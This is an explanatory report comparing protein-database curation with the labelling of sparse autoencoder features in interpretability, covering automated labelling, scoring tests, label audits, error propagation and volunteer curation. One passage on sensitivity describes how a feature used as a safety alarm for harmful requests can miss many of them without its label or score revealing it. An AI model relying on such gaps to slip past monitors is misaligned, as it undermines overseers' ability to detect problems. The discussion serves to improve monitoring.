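Other tools read papers and data records. *GOFlowLLM* (2026) has a language model draft GO annotations for RNAs that don't code for proteins and write out its reasoning so that a curator can check it quickly. *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease* (2025) describes a similar tool for treatments. Its developers think it speeds up curation a good deal, but they still want an expert to review everything. UniProt's curators have been testing language models for writing first-pass summaries of papers.

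*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (2026) provides the most informative comparison with human curators. Given records of gene-activity experiments, GPT-4o chose the right standard term for the mouse strain in 77% of cases and for the cell line in 59%. The best models of 2026 were not statistically significantly better. Many of the mistakes came from typing errors or inconsistent names in the records and papers, which a more capable annotator can't always resolve. GPT-4o also revealed mistakes by human curators in more than 200 experiments, about 2% of the total.

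Software works alone in the unreviewed tier and mostly makes suggestions in the reviewed tier. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* (2026) points out that readers can trace each statement in an entry to a paper, a rule or an algorithm. This lets them tell which has happened.

### How a language model labels a feature

Neuronpedia's collection of more than 50 million labels is nearly all TrEMBL. If a person took five minutes to check each label, the job would take over four million hours. A procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023 does the work instead, and Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, outline the version now standard:

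1. Run a large collection of text through the model and save passages in which the feature is active. Researchers usually take the strongest examples, sometimes with a sample of weaker ones.
2. Show the passages to a language model and ask it to describe what they have in common. The answer is the label.
3. Give a language model the label and some new passages, without showing it the activations. Ask it to predict where the feature is active.
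4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity and compute a score.

In the original version, the model predicted the feature's strength at every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. A detection score takes less computation because the model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. The passages and results in this small example for the Texas feature (number 8460) are invented. Five of the ten passages activate the feature, and the language model has to identify them using the label "references to the state of Texas and its related institutions".

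| Passage about | Feature active? | Model's pick? |
|---|---|---|
| The University of Texas | Yes | Yes |
| A rodeo in Fort Worth | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital in Houston | Yes | Yes |
| The Texas Senate | Yes | Yes |
| An oil field in Oklahoma | Yes | No |
| A Texas hold 'em poker game | No | Yes |
| A recipe for lentil soup | No | No |
| Football in Madrid | No | No |
| A Python error message | No | No |
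| The French Revolution | No | No |

The model is right about four of the active passages and four of the inactive ones, so the score is (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

A worse label could score higher on this test. Given the label "the southern United States", the model might pick the oil field instead of the poker game and score 1.0, even if the feature is never active on Georgia or Florida, because the test contains no passages about either state. The score therefore depends as much on the choice of inactive passages as on the label.

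The even split between active and inactive passages also hides false alarms. Suppose a model using this label catches 80% of the tokens on which the feature is active and wrongly picks 1% of the others. It would score about 0.9 on a balanced test. But the Texas feature is active on only 487 of every 100,000 tokens. In that much ordinary text, the model would pick about 390 active tokens and 995 inactive ones, so most of its picks would be wrong.

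### What a good score leaves untested

A feature can be accurately labeled "Texas" and still be inactive on half of all passages about Texas. A detection test would rarely reveal this, because its active passages are all ones where the feature responded, and its inactive passages usually come from general text, which seldom mentions Texas.

Tian and colleagues measured this property, which they call sensitivity. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They didn't show it the label, so a bad label could not cause a low count. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had label scores of 0.9 or more. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

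In blind comparisons with real examples, people rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the quality of the passages doesn't explain the failures. The share of insensitive features in the whole dictionary is less certain, because the researchers had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, including the rare ones.

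Whether six per cent is tolerable depends on the use. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature is active on only some of them, a company that uses it as an alarm will miss the rest and won't learn of the problem from the label or its score.

The other gap is causal. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object that a label written from active passages describes a correlation, because it covers when the feature is active but not what switching it off would change in the model. They work from the model's weights instead. Multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores shows which output tokens the feature should make more likely, without using any text.

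Liu and Deng then tested such predictions by setting features to zero. In 16 sets of tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they paired features that favoured a coherent group of tokens with features from the same layer that did not. In 88 to 100% of the pairs, removing the feature that favoured a coherent group had the larger effect on the score of the feature's top token. But only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models favoured a coherent group, by thresholds that Liu and Deng chose themselves. Many of the others may have effects inside the model that a list of output tokens doesn't show.

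### Labelling whole graphs

An attribution graph needs a second round of labelling, in which a researcher sorts its features into groups, such as those about Texas, before anyone can follow the model's steps from Dallas to Austin. Sorting by hand can take an hour or two per graph.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu used GPT-5 mini to write the labels. It labelled each feature from five passages in which the feature was active and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups and assigned the rest in batches. Finally, it merged duplicate groups and dropped irrelevant ones. The process cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of nearly 600.

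The researchers compared the automatic groups with people's groupings of 15 graphs. In a detection test like the one above, the human groups scored 81.8% and the automatic ones scored between 81.7% and 84.2%, depending on how many features GPT-5 mini sorted. Random groups scored 54.7%. In a second test, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time with human groups and at least 80.8% with automatic ones.

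That second result doesn't show that GPT-5 mini understands the graphs better than people do, because the model grouped features by reading their descriptions and the test rewards groups whose descriptions are similar. People also consider a feature's position and connections in the graph, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge their method ignores. On arithmetic prompts, the model's groups were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew was there.

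The test on capitals is stronger because the right answer was known. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The method found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. Of the graphs for the other three prompts, two contained suitable features that the method had missed and one contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct capital less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

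The low cost also makes a new kind of search possible. The researchers labelled the graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which would have taken one person at least six months by hand. They had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting the graphs were, looked at ten themselves, and found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active on the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which doesn't mention water. The model was apparently preparing to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

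### Evidence codes for features

The note of method and model beside each Neuronpedia label does roughly what IEA does for a protein. A fuller list of codes for the evidence behind a label could look like this:

| Code | What somebody has done | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| NONE | Looked at the active passages and found no pattern | Whether a better method would find one |
| COPY | Copied the label from a matching feature, for example in the base version of a fine-tuned model | Whether the role has changed |
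| TOP | Seen the pattern in the top examples | Weaker activations and new text |
| DETECT | Used the label to predict activity on new text | Passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature |
| SENSE | Written new passages of the same kind and found that they activate the feature | Any effect on the model |
| WEIGHTS | Read from the weights which tokens the feature promotes | Whether this matters in practice |
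| CHANGE | Suppressed or strengthened the feature and seen the effect that the label predicts | Other prompts and settings |
| REPEAT | Repeated another group's intervention and got the same result | Other models |

CHANGE is the code most like IMP, since suppressing a feature is much like disabling a gene. As in GO, each code should apply to one statement about a feature, so a feature might have SENSE for "is active on mentions of Texas" and only WEIGHTS for "promotes the names of Texan cities". Readers could then search for SENSE if they want to build a safety monitor, or CHANGE if they want to steer a model.

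Feature 8460's label would get TOP, and would also get DETECT once someone has scored it. The Texas features in that graph would get CHANGE because of Lin's steering experiment on the Dallas prompt. Patel and colleagues' tests on the same kind of prompt nearly qualify for REPEAT, but a curator would first have to check whether they suppressed the same features.

GO's codes mix two kinds of information, because IEA means that a program made the annotation, while the other codes describe the evidence. This worked when programs could only predict and only people could do experiments. In interpretability, a language model can run an intervention, and a researcher can write a label after skimming three passages. If the author and the tests have separate fields, as in the minimum record for the Texas feature, an entry can count as reviewed based on its tests. People would still need to decide which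 features get the most resource-intensive tests, and the obvious candidates are those that a published claim or a working safety monitor depends on.

### Why store labels at all?

If labelling a graph costs 5 cents, there is a good case for generating labels when a researcher needs them and discarding them afterwards. Next year's model may write better labels than the stored ones. Fresh labels can also suit the question. Patel and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to use the prompt to decide how fine its groups should be, so for the Dallas sentence it might group several southern states together but keep Texas separate. And most of the labels in a collection of 50 million will probably never be read.

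Generating new labels each time causes problems when other people need to know what a label was. Language models word their answers differently from one run to the next, so readers of a paper that reports "a deception feature" can check little unless they can see that label and the passages behind it. If one team counts the deception features in a model this year and another counts them in its successor next year, each with new labels, a difference could come from the models or from the labellers.

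UniProt's recent pruning shows that users need a way to trace entries a database has removed. About 126 million entries dropped out of its main collection in 2025, and one protein family was due to lose all 686 of its members there in 2026. Their sequences are still in UniParc, UniProt's archive, with links to the original records. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder argue that the entries are harder to find and have lost much of their context, but someone who finds an old accession number in a paper can still trace it.

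A feature repository could likewise discard labels nobody uses. It could write most labels on demand and delete them afterward, but keep a permanent copy, with a date and version number, of any label that someone cites, tests or disputes. It should store intervention results permanently in any case, since they take more resources to produce than labels.

Stored labels matter most for corrections. Suppose a researcher discovers that a feature labelled "Texas" is actually about cattle. If the label is stored, the researcher can attach the objection to the entry, where the next reader will see it. If labels are generated only on demand, the next reader's model will be given the same top passages and may well write "Texas" again.

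## How do wrong labels spread, and how accurate are feature labels now?

Wrong labels spread mainly through copying. In protein databases, software gives a new sequence the annotation of a similar one, so a single mistake can spread to many entries. Outsiders have had little power to correct these mistakes. Researchers don't often copy labels from one feature to another yet, but many feature labels are wrong to begin with. Researchers have published overall estimates of label quality for only two dictionaries. About a tenth of the features had a good label in one, and about half did in the other.

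### Errors in protein databases

To measure how often annotations are wrong, researchers need proteins whose functions they already know from experiments. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) used 37 families of well-studied enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. All members of a family carry out the same reaction. The families belong to six superfamilies, and members of the same superfamily look alike but can carry out different reactions.

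The team collected 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to these families. The databases were Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways) and NR, a protein collection drawn largely from GenBank. A correctly annotated sequence had to pass four tests:

1. It matches the known patterns of the superfamily.
2. It matches the patterns of the particular family.
3. It has the amino acids that the reaction requires.
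4. It scores high enough against a statistical model of the family.

In Swiss-Prot, almost every sequence passed in four of the six superfamilies. In the other three databases, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. For ten of the 37 families, the error rate was above 80% in at least one database. In NR, 85% of the errors were overpredictions, meaning the annotation named a more specific function than the evidence supported.

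The tests held up well. Published experiments contradicted the team on only six of 1,155 sequences it had called misannotated. Laboratories later studied 27 more of the proteins and found that the team had classified 26 correctly.

The share of sequences in NR with a wrong annotation had also risen, from almost none of those submitted in 1993 to about 40% of those from 2005. Better methods and more data had not lowered the error rate, at least for these families.

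These rates don't apply to protein databases as a whole, because Schnoes and colleagues chose superfamilies in which similar enzymes do different things. Guessing an enzyme's function from similarity is most likely to fail in those superfamilies. This may be why Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz found electronic annotations fairly reliable when they checked a much wider range of them against later experiments.

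A 2021 laboratory study suggests that misannotation was still a problem. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 sequences from one enzyme class and found that many lacked the predicted activity. It found four other activities instead. Judging by their sequences, at least 78% of the proteins in the class may be misannotated.

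### How one mistake becomes many

When a laboratory sequences a genome, software typically compares each new protein with those already in the databases and copies the annotation of the closest match. The copied annotation can be wrong because the two proteins have different functions despite being similar, or because the older entry was already wrong. The error can then be copied from the new entry into later ones.

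One bacterial protein in NR was labeled mandelate racemase, but its sequence fits a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Schnoes and colleagues found 11 very similar sequences with the same label, so the mistake had probably spread by copying.

Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of introducing an error, and no later copy repairs one. The chance that an annotation is still right after *n* copies is then 0.95ⁿ, or 95% after one copy, 77% after five, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty.

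The length of the chain matters more than the total number of copies. If software copies ten annotations directly from a tested protein, each copy has a 95% chance of being right. If it instead makes each copy from the previous one, the tenth has a 60% chance.

In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues built a general probabilistic model of a growing database and found that repeatedly copying labels steadily lowers the database's quality. Gilks and Audit later applied the theory to hierarchical sequence databases.

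Copying a label can also remove a necessary qualification. Pfam, a database of protein families, used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a broad group of proteins with many functions. Software attached the name to individual proteins, where it reads as if one enzyme carries out both reactions, though no enzyme in that superfamily does.

The evidence for copying in NR is strong but indirect. Schnoes and colleagues mapped the sequences by date and found that a single wrong entry from an early year was often followed by similar sequences with the same wrong annotation. The records didn't show where each annotation had come from, so the team could not trace individual copies.

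### Why wrong entries stayed wrong

Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong entries in NR some time after downloading them. Three had been corrected, one had lost its annotation, and the other 107 were unchanged.

Errors in GenBank persisted mainly because it is an archive, so only the submitter may change a record, including its annotations. Someone who finds a mistake can write to the submitter, but that person may have retired or lost interest. Even if the original record is corrected, the copies stay wrong if nobody knows where they are.

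In a 2008 letter to *Science*, more than 250 mycologists asked that outsiders be allowed to attach corrections to GenBank records, because many fungal sequences there had the wrong species name. They based the proposal on herbaria, where a botanist who disagrees with an identification adds a new slip beside the old one. David Lipman, then director of NCBI, which runs GenBank, refused because he thought that changing other people's records went against the idea of an archive.

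Lipman had a point about altering records, since a record cited in a paper by its accession number should stay as it was. But a correction slip added to a herbarium sheet leaves the original label in place. The mycologists got something close to what they wanted in UNITE, a separate database where experts can re-identify fungal sequences taken from GenBank, though it only helps people who know to look there.

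Besides wrong names and functions, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) discusses contamination, in which a record contains DNA from another organism. For example, if a sample of plant tissue contains bacteria, software may file a bacterial gene under the plant's name. In 2020, Martin Steinegger and Steven Salzberg searched GenBank for sequences that appeared in organisms too distantly related to share them, and found more than two million contaminated entries.

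Two people could run that search because contamination often shows up in the sequence itself. NCBI now has software that screens genomes for it. A wrong function label is much harder to find, because confirming what a gene or protein does usually requires an experiment.

### Three audits of feature labels

Few people have checked feature labels by hand. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) did so in *SAEVerbalizer* because they wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels as training data. They randomly sampled 200 of the about 262,000 features in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B.

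For 155 of the 200 features, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label and 22 had an inaccurate one.

With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 8% to 17%. The share of accurate labels among coherent features is much less certain because the sample included only 45 such features. It was 51%, with an interval of about 37% to 65%.

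The bigger uncertainty is whether this dictionary is typical. It is large, and large dictionaries contain many rare features. Gemma Scope 2 also used a training method that tends to put the most useful features first, and Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels were more common among features with low numbers. Someone who browses those features will get a better impression of the labels than the 11.5% figure would give. The paper doesn't report how many people judged the features or whether they agreed.

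Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, reached a higher figure for a smaller dictionary, which has 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They built an interface that shows a feature's activating passages next to labels from three language models. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort features into five categories, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgments to the whole dictionary:

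| Verdict | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels describe the feature well | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the passages | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a pattern in spelling or wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By this count, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. But each researcher gave a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 features, and the classifier that judged the rest did badly. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set that one of them had prepared with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure for which 1 is perfect, the researchers' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Protein annotation software extends a few human judgments to thousands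 of similar cases in much the same way, with similar problems.

The total for well-explained features may still be roughly right. Among the features that the researchers judged by hand, the well-explained share was 47%, 47% and 58%. These weren't random samples, though, since the software chose many of the features because they were typical or hard to classify.

The gap between 11.5% and about 50% probably has several causes. The dictionaries differ in size and come from different models. The researchers using DECODE also saw three labels for each feature, so a good label could make up for a bad one.

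In both audits, the most common problem was a feature without a clear pattern. Such features outnumbered wrong labels for coherent features by seven to one in Meng and colleagues' sample, and missed patterns by at least five to one in Kim and colleagues' totals. A better labelling model would therefore fix only a minority of the bad entries. The others need better dictionaries, or need to be labelled as having no known pattern.

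In a third audit, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and other models to describe Llama's features, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. A language model scored each new description against the stored label. The team then examined 100 descriptions that appeared to be wrong because they had received the lowest possible score.

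Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5% of these apparent failures, and the judging model's mistakes for another 11%. In about 18%, the feature was active too rarely to describe properly. Only about 28% were clearly errors by the trained model.

One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its Neuronpedia label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

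Li and colleagues looked only at cases where the description and the label disagreed completely. Bad labels are more common in such cases, so the 43.5% is not an error rate for Neuronpedia. The figure does show that a benchmark built on these labels can badly underrate a good labelling method.

### Where a wrong feature label can travel

Someone searching the labels for features about contrasts would not find the "rather than" feature, while someone interested in algorithms might find it and try to steer with it. People usually notice an irrelevant result when they open its page and read the passages, but they can't notice a relevant feature that is missing from the results.

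Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels to train both the models that described features and the model that scored some of the descriptions. If the labels have a consistent bias, all of these models could learn it, and the biased descriptions would still score well.

Random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones when a model is trained on many labels. The retrained Llama's descriptions predicted the features' activity at least as well as the original labels did, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43. The model had apparently learned what most of the labels had in common and ignored some of the noise. Software that copies an annotation from a single protein also copies any mistake in it. Training wouldn't remove a mistake shared by most of the labels, such as describing the topic and overlooking the spelling.

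Meng and colleagues filtered the labels before training on them. A language model checked whether the passages had a consistent pattern, whether the label was specific, and whether it fitted each passage. The researchers read 50 of the labels that passed, along with their passages, and found the pairs generally sound. They still warn that their model may inherit mistakes from the labels that remained.

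In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are active when Gemma 3 grades good or bad summaries. They found 140 and looked them up on Neuronpedia, where 113 had labels, all written by the same small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The largest recognisable groups of labels were about numbers and computer code.

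A few labels fitted the grading task well, including "writing style, tone, and polish" and "errors and mistakes", but Haldar and colleagues reported that the set as a whole matched poorly. They noted that a label based on general web text may not describe what a feature does while a model is grading. The features still predicted expert ratings quite well. The study did not test the labels' accuracy, so they may be accurate for web text.

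### False discoveries among features

A paper can also mislead by choosing the wrong features, even if their labels are accurate. If researchers tested all 32,768 features in a dictionary for a link with positive film reviews, about 1,640 would pass a conventional 5% test by chance, even if none had anything to do with film reviews. Geneticists have long corrected for this when they test thousands of genes at once.

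Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed one of their methods for features. The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia 70M. It worked as follows:

1. For each feature, generate a decoy called a knockoff. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but adds no information about whether a review is positive.
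2. Train a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of a review from all the features and decoys together.
3. Subtract the weight the classifier gives the decoy from the weight it gives the original, ignoring the signs of the weights. Call the result W.
4. Keep the features for which W is at least some threshold *t*.

A useless feature should lose to its decoy about as often as it beats it. The number of features with W at or below −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones got through at the top. The method picks the lowest *t* for which

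(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

so that no more than about 10% of the chosen features should be false discoveries on average. It chose 129 of the 512. For that to satisfy the formula, at most 11 features can have lost to their decoys by the same margin.

Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for French cities may be real but irrelevant to whether someone liked a film. The guarantee also depends on how closely the decoys resemble the features. The experiment drew the decoys from a bell-shaped distribution, but many features in a sparse autoencoder are zero most of the time.

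Haldar and colleagues used a simpler check. They shuffled the expert ratings among the summaries 199 times and repeated the search each time. In Gemma 3, they found between 42 and 87 features for each aspect of quality with the real ratings, and about 2 to 5 on average with shuffled ratings. Any paper that picks features out of a large dictionary could include a test like this, which would show whether the features are linked to the task but not whether their labels are right.

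### Three remedies

**Quality flags.** Schnoes and colleagues recommended using evidence codes and annotating a protein only as specifically as the evidence allows. For features, the most useful code at first would be NONE, which marks a feature with no visible pattern. In Meng and colleagues' sample, NONE would have been right for 155 of 200 features, and a program like their filter could suggest it automatically.

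A flag based on label scores alone would be less useful. When Kim and colleagues used fixed score thresholds instead of researchers' judgment, 58% of the features without a coherent pattern were classified as well explained. The scores also didn't reveal when a pattern had been split arbitrarily between features. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate until a researcher compared the two features.

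A feature repository has less reason than GenBank to restrict corrections, because a program wrote most of the labels and no author needs to defend them. It could keep the old label and add the new one beside it, as herbaria do. Reviewers should see the passages before the label. One of the researchers using DECODE read the machine's suggestions first and later reversed three verdicts, which Kim and colleagues attributed to the influence of those suggestions.

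The drawback is the time it takes. The researchers needed about 45 to 55 seconds to decide whether a feature's labels were adequate. At 50 seconds per feature, one person would need about 3,600 hours to check every feature in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary that Meng and colleagues sampled.

Feature repositories have their biggest advantage over protein databases in automatic re-testing. A program could run a version of Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test that writes new passages from the label instead of from examples. For the "rather than" feature, a few paragraphs about algorithms without any contrasts would probably have exposed the mistake. The model that writes the passages should not be the one that wrote the label, because it may misread the feature the same way again.

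Re-testing should probably come first, because it can find suspicious entries without taking up people's time, and reviewers could then concentrate on the labels that fail. When curators copy a label to a fine-tuned model, they should take it from the entry where somebody tested it, not from another copy. Otherwise, errors would compound as labels pass through several generations of fine-tuned models, as they do in protein annotations.

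Even a quick correction won't reach people who have already downloaded the old label, so papers and training sets should record which version of each label they used. When a label changes, a program could then list the work that relied on it. Schnoes and colleagues could not do this for the copied annotations in NR.

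## Can volunteers curate, and what credit do they need?

Volunteers can curate, but few do unless somebody asks them directly. Biologists have mostly ignored open invitations to improve any entry they like. They respond much more often to an e-mail about a paper they have just published, and several databases now rely on such e-mails for part of their curation.

### Wikis for genes and proteins

WikiProteins had the most ambitious launch. *Calling on a million minds for community annotation in WikiProteins* (Mons, Ashburner and colleagues, 2008) presented an editable site already filled with data from major databases, and invited a million people to annotate a million concepts. Its 23 authors included Jimmy Wales, co-founder of Wikipedia, and Amos Bairoch, the creator of Swiss-Prot. *Integrated Bio-Search* (Masseroli, Mons and colleagues, 2014) reported that the 2008 paper had collected more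 than 120 citations, but that the site had drawn far less annotation than that interest suggested and had closed. Swiss-Prot's 2007 "adopt a protein" scheme, which asked specialists to look after the entry for their protein, didn't last either.

EcoliWiki, for the bacterium *E. coli*, survived longer with very few editors. Its director promoted it persistently at conferences. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* (Karp, 2016) reports that an average of 46 people made 583 updates a year between 2007 and 2010. This fell to 10 people and 76 updates a year between 2013 and 2015, for an organism with more than 4,000 genes.

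Gene Wiki did much better by working inside Wikipedia. The project created Wikipedia articles for more than 10,000 human genes, and Karp counts 6,830 editors and 1.42 million words. *Wikidata and the bibliography of life* describes the strategy as taking the data to an existing community instead of hoping one will form around a new site. Rfam, a database of RNA families, also keeps its text descriptions in Wikipedia.

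Fewer people contributed biological knowledge than edited the articles. *Collective intelligence defines biological functions in Wikipedia* examined 12,380 users who had edited a set of protein pages and related articles, and found that most had made general changes such as formatting. The articles are prose, so a program can't search them the way it can search Gene Ontology annotations. Interpretability researchers probably couldn't use Wikipedia in the same way, because it expects articles to have independent published sources and almost no model features have them.

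### Asking authors about their own papers

FlyBase's curators tried two ways of getting authors to fill in the same form, an open invitation and a direct request. More than 2,000 fruit fly papers appear each year, and the curators have to decide which ones to read closely. In February 2009 they put the form online so that authors could list the genes in a paper and tick the kinds of data it contained. *Directly e-mailing authors of newly published papers encourages community curation* (Bunt, Grumbling and colleagues, 2012) reports that the form received about nine submissions a month, and that a more visible link on the home page made no difference.

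In October 2010 the curators began e-mailing the corresponding author of each new paper a link to a form that already contained the paper's details. Submissions rose to about 63 a month. In the first nine months, 568 of 1,282 e-mails (44%) led to a completed form, and authors who replied usually did so within two days. Unprompted submissions stayed at about nine a month, so the e-mails almost certainly caused the increase.

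Authors ticked exactly the right boxes for only 60% of the papers that curators later checked. The errors did little harm, because the curators only needed to know which papers to read first. If curators had relied on the authors alone, they would have overlooked 4 of 748 papers and wrongly prioritized 74 others. Bunt and colleagues estimate that the scheme saves two to three months of a curator's time each year.

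Other databases have sent similar requests, with these results:

| Database | What authors do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| FlyBase | List genes and tick the kinds of data in a new paper | 44% in 2010–11, about 40% in 2022 |
| Saccharomyces Genome Database (baker's yeast) | Answer a few questions about a new paper | About 60% in 2017 |
| WormBase, general form | List genes and kinds of data, or since 2019 correct a list that software has drawn up | 40% in 2009–11, 18% in 2017–18, 26% in 2021 |
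| WormBase, phenotype form | Describe the traits of mutants in standard terms | 16% in 2015–17 |
| PomBase (fission yeast) | Annotate the whole paper | 18% in 2013, 57% in 2025 |

The figures for 2022 and for baker's yeast come from the databases' own reports, *FlyBase* and *Outreach and online training services at the Saccharomyces Genome Database*.

WormBase's two forms suggest that larger tasks discourage people. *WormBase 2017* reports that 2,282 requests for phenotypes brought in annotations for 362 papers. *WormBase*, a 2019 report, states that when the curators later sent the requests in large automated batches, 8,144 e-mails brought feedback on only about 476 papers, though some e-mails were repeats.

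WormBase's short general form asked authors to type in everything as free text, and its response rate fell by more than half in under a decade. *Text mining meets community curation* (Arnaboldi, Raciti and colleagues, 2020) describes its replacement, in which software reads the paper and fills in the form for the author to correct. In the first five months, about as many authors replied as before, but they supplied more and better data. With the old form, authors had typed in only the few genes they thought most important. The response rate has since recovered somewhat, to 26% according to *WormBase in 2022*.

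### Why PomBase can ask for more

PomBase gives authors the most demanding task and has one of the best response rates. Authors use an online tool called Canto to list the genes in their paper, choose standard terms for what each gene does, and record the evidence. Carme, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) report in *PomBase in 2026* that authors have worked on 1,293 of the 4,805 papers curated in Canto and have supplied about a quarter of the annotations. Their help matters a great deal because PomBase has only two curators and one developer.

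PomBase's 57% isn't directly comparable with FlyBase's 44%, because it counts authors who accepted a request, and its curators send reminders every few months. Some authors have curated a paper after four or five reminders. Still, PomBase's rate has more than tripled since 2013.

Fission yeast researchers are also an unusually close community. Lock, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Community curation in PomBase*, estimate that there are about 2,000 of them and report that 81% of survey respondents used the database daily or weekly. A named curator signs each invitation, and authors sometimes write back to apologise for being late. Lock and colleagues acknowledge that the curators have changed many things at once without a control group, so nobody knows which change helped most.

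A professional curator at PomBase checks every submission. Authors typically make beginners' mistakes about the database's conventions. One recorded a mutant as resistant to a chemical because it grew better than another mutant, but PomBase compares mutants with normal yeast. Authors also catch curators' mistakes, such as a trait attached to the wrong mutant. Lock and colleagues see no difference in accuracy between authors and curators, but find authors much less likely to annotate everything in a paper.

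Karp, who ran professionally curated databases of bacterial metabolism, doubts that such schemes save money, because authors' time costs money too and each author has to learn conventions that a curator already knows. An author is also likely to copy the paper's errors into the database, whereas an outsider might notice them. Lock and colleagues reply that the exchange between author and curator produces better annotations than either would alone. Karp's objection is strongest for complex entries that an author fills in once every few years. It is much weaker for FlyBase's form, since the author already knows which genes the paper is about and a curator would take 20 to 30 minutes to find out.

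Contributors don't have to be authors. FlyBase's curators also wanted a short summary of what each well-studied gene does, and estimated that one curator would need more than three years to write about 5,000 of them. *Building a pipeline to solicit expert knowledge from the community* (Antonazzo, Urbano and colleagues, 2020) describes how FlyBase ranked researchers by their work on each gene and e-mailed the most likely expert. About 1,800 summaries arrived within three months. An earlier FlyBase wiki for genes had drawn little response, and by 2019 only 86 unsolicited summaries had arrived. Experts were much less helpful when the curators asked them about more than four genes.

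Direct requests sometimes fail too. In the 2000s, Karp's team asked authors to review the entries curators had made from their papers, and so few replied that the team gave up. Requests also need good timing and some visible benefit to the author. FlyBase's curators got a 35% response rate when they wrote to authors about papers 2 to 13 months old, compared with 44% for new papers.

### Credit for contributors and curators

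Most of the successful schemes name their contributors. FlyBase has a page thanking everyone who wrote a gene summary, and PomBase shows the curating author's name beside the paper. UniProt opened a form for community submissions in 2019 and had received 3,967 of them by 2024. According to Bateman and colleagues, it identifies each contributor by ORCID, a permanent number for a researcher. By 2021, roughly half of the submissions had come from people who had not written the paper concerned, according to *A crowdsourcing open platform for literature curation in UniProt*. Some volunteers who trained under a curator at a zebrafish database received more credit. The database recorded what each had done, and they became co-authors of *The Zebrafish GenomeWiki*.

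Volunteers may like being named on a web page, but it rarely helps them get a job. Masseroli and colleagues argue that until such contributions affect careers, databases will depend on an "altruistic few". One solution is to turn curation into something that employers and funders already count. Seven lab heads told PomBase's curators that they had listed their curation in grant proposals as a form of data sharing, and 22 more planned to.

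The journal *Nucleic Acids Research* does something similar for the people who run databases. Each year it publishes an issue of papers that introduce or update databases, which other scientists can cite. *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) counts 3,055 such papers between 1991 and 2016, covering 1,727 databases. A curator who joins an old database can become an author on its next update. But the system rewards launching a database more reliably than maintaining one. Among databases whose papers appeared before 2013, 842 had only their first paper and 515 had at least one update. The journal normally accepts an update only every other year.

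Citation counts also leave out much of a database's use. A biologist may mention UniProt by name, or give the Protein Data Bank accession number 4HHB for haemoglobin, without citing a paper about either database. Anyone who counts only formal citations will therefore undervalue the people who maintain these databases.

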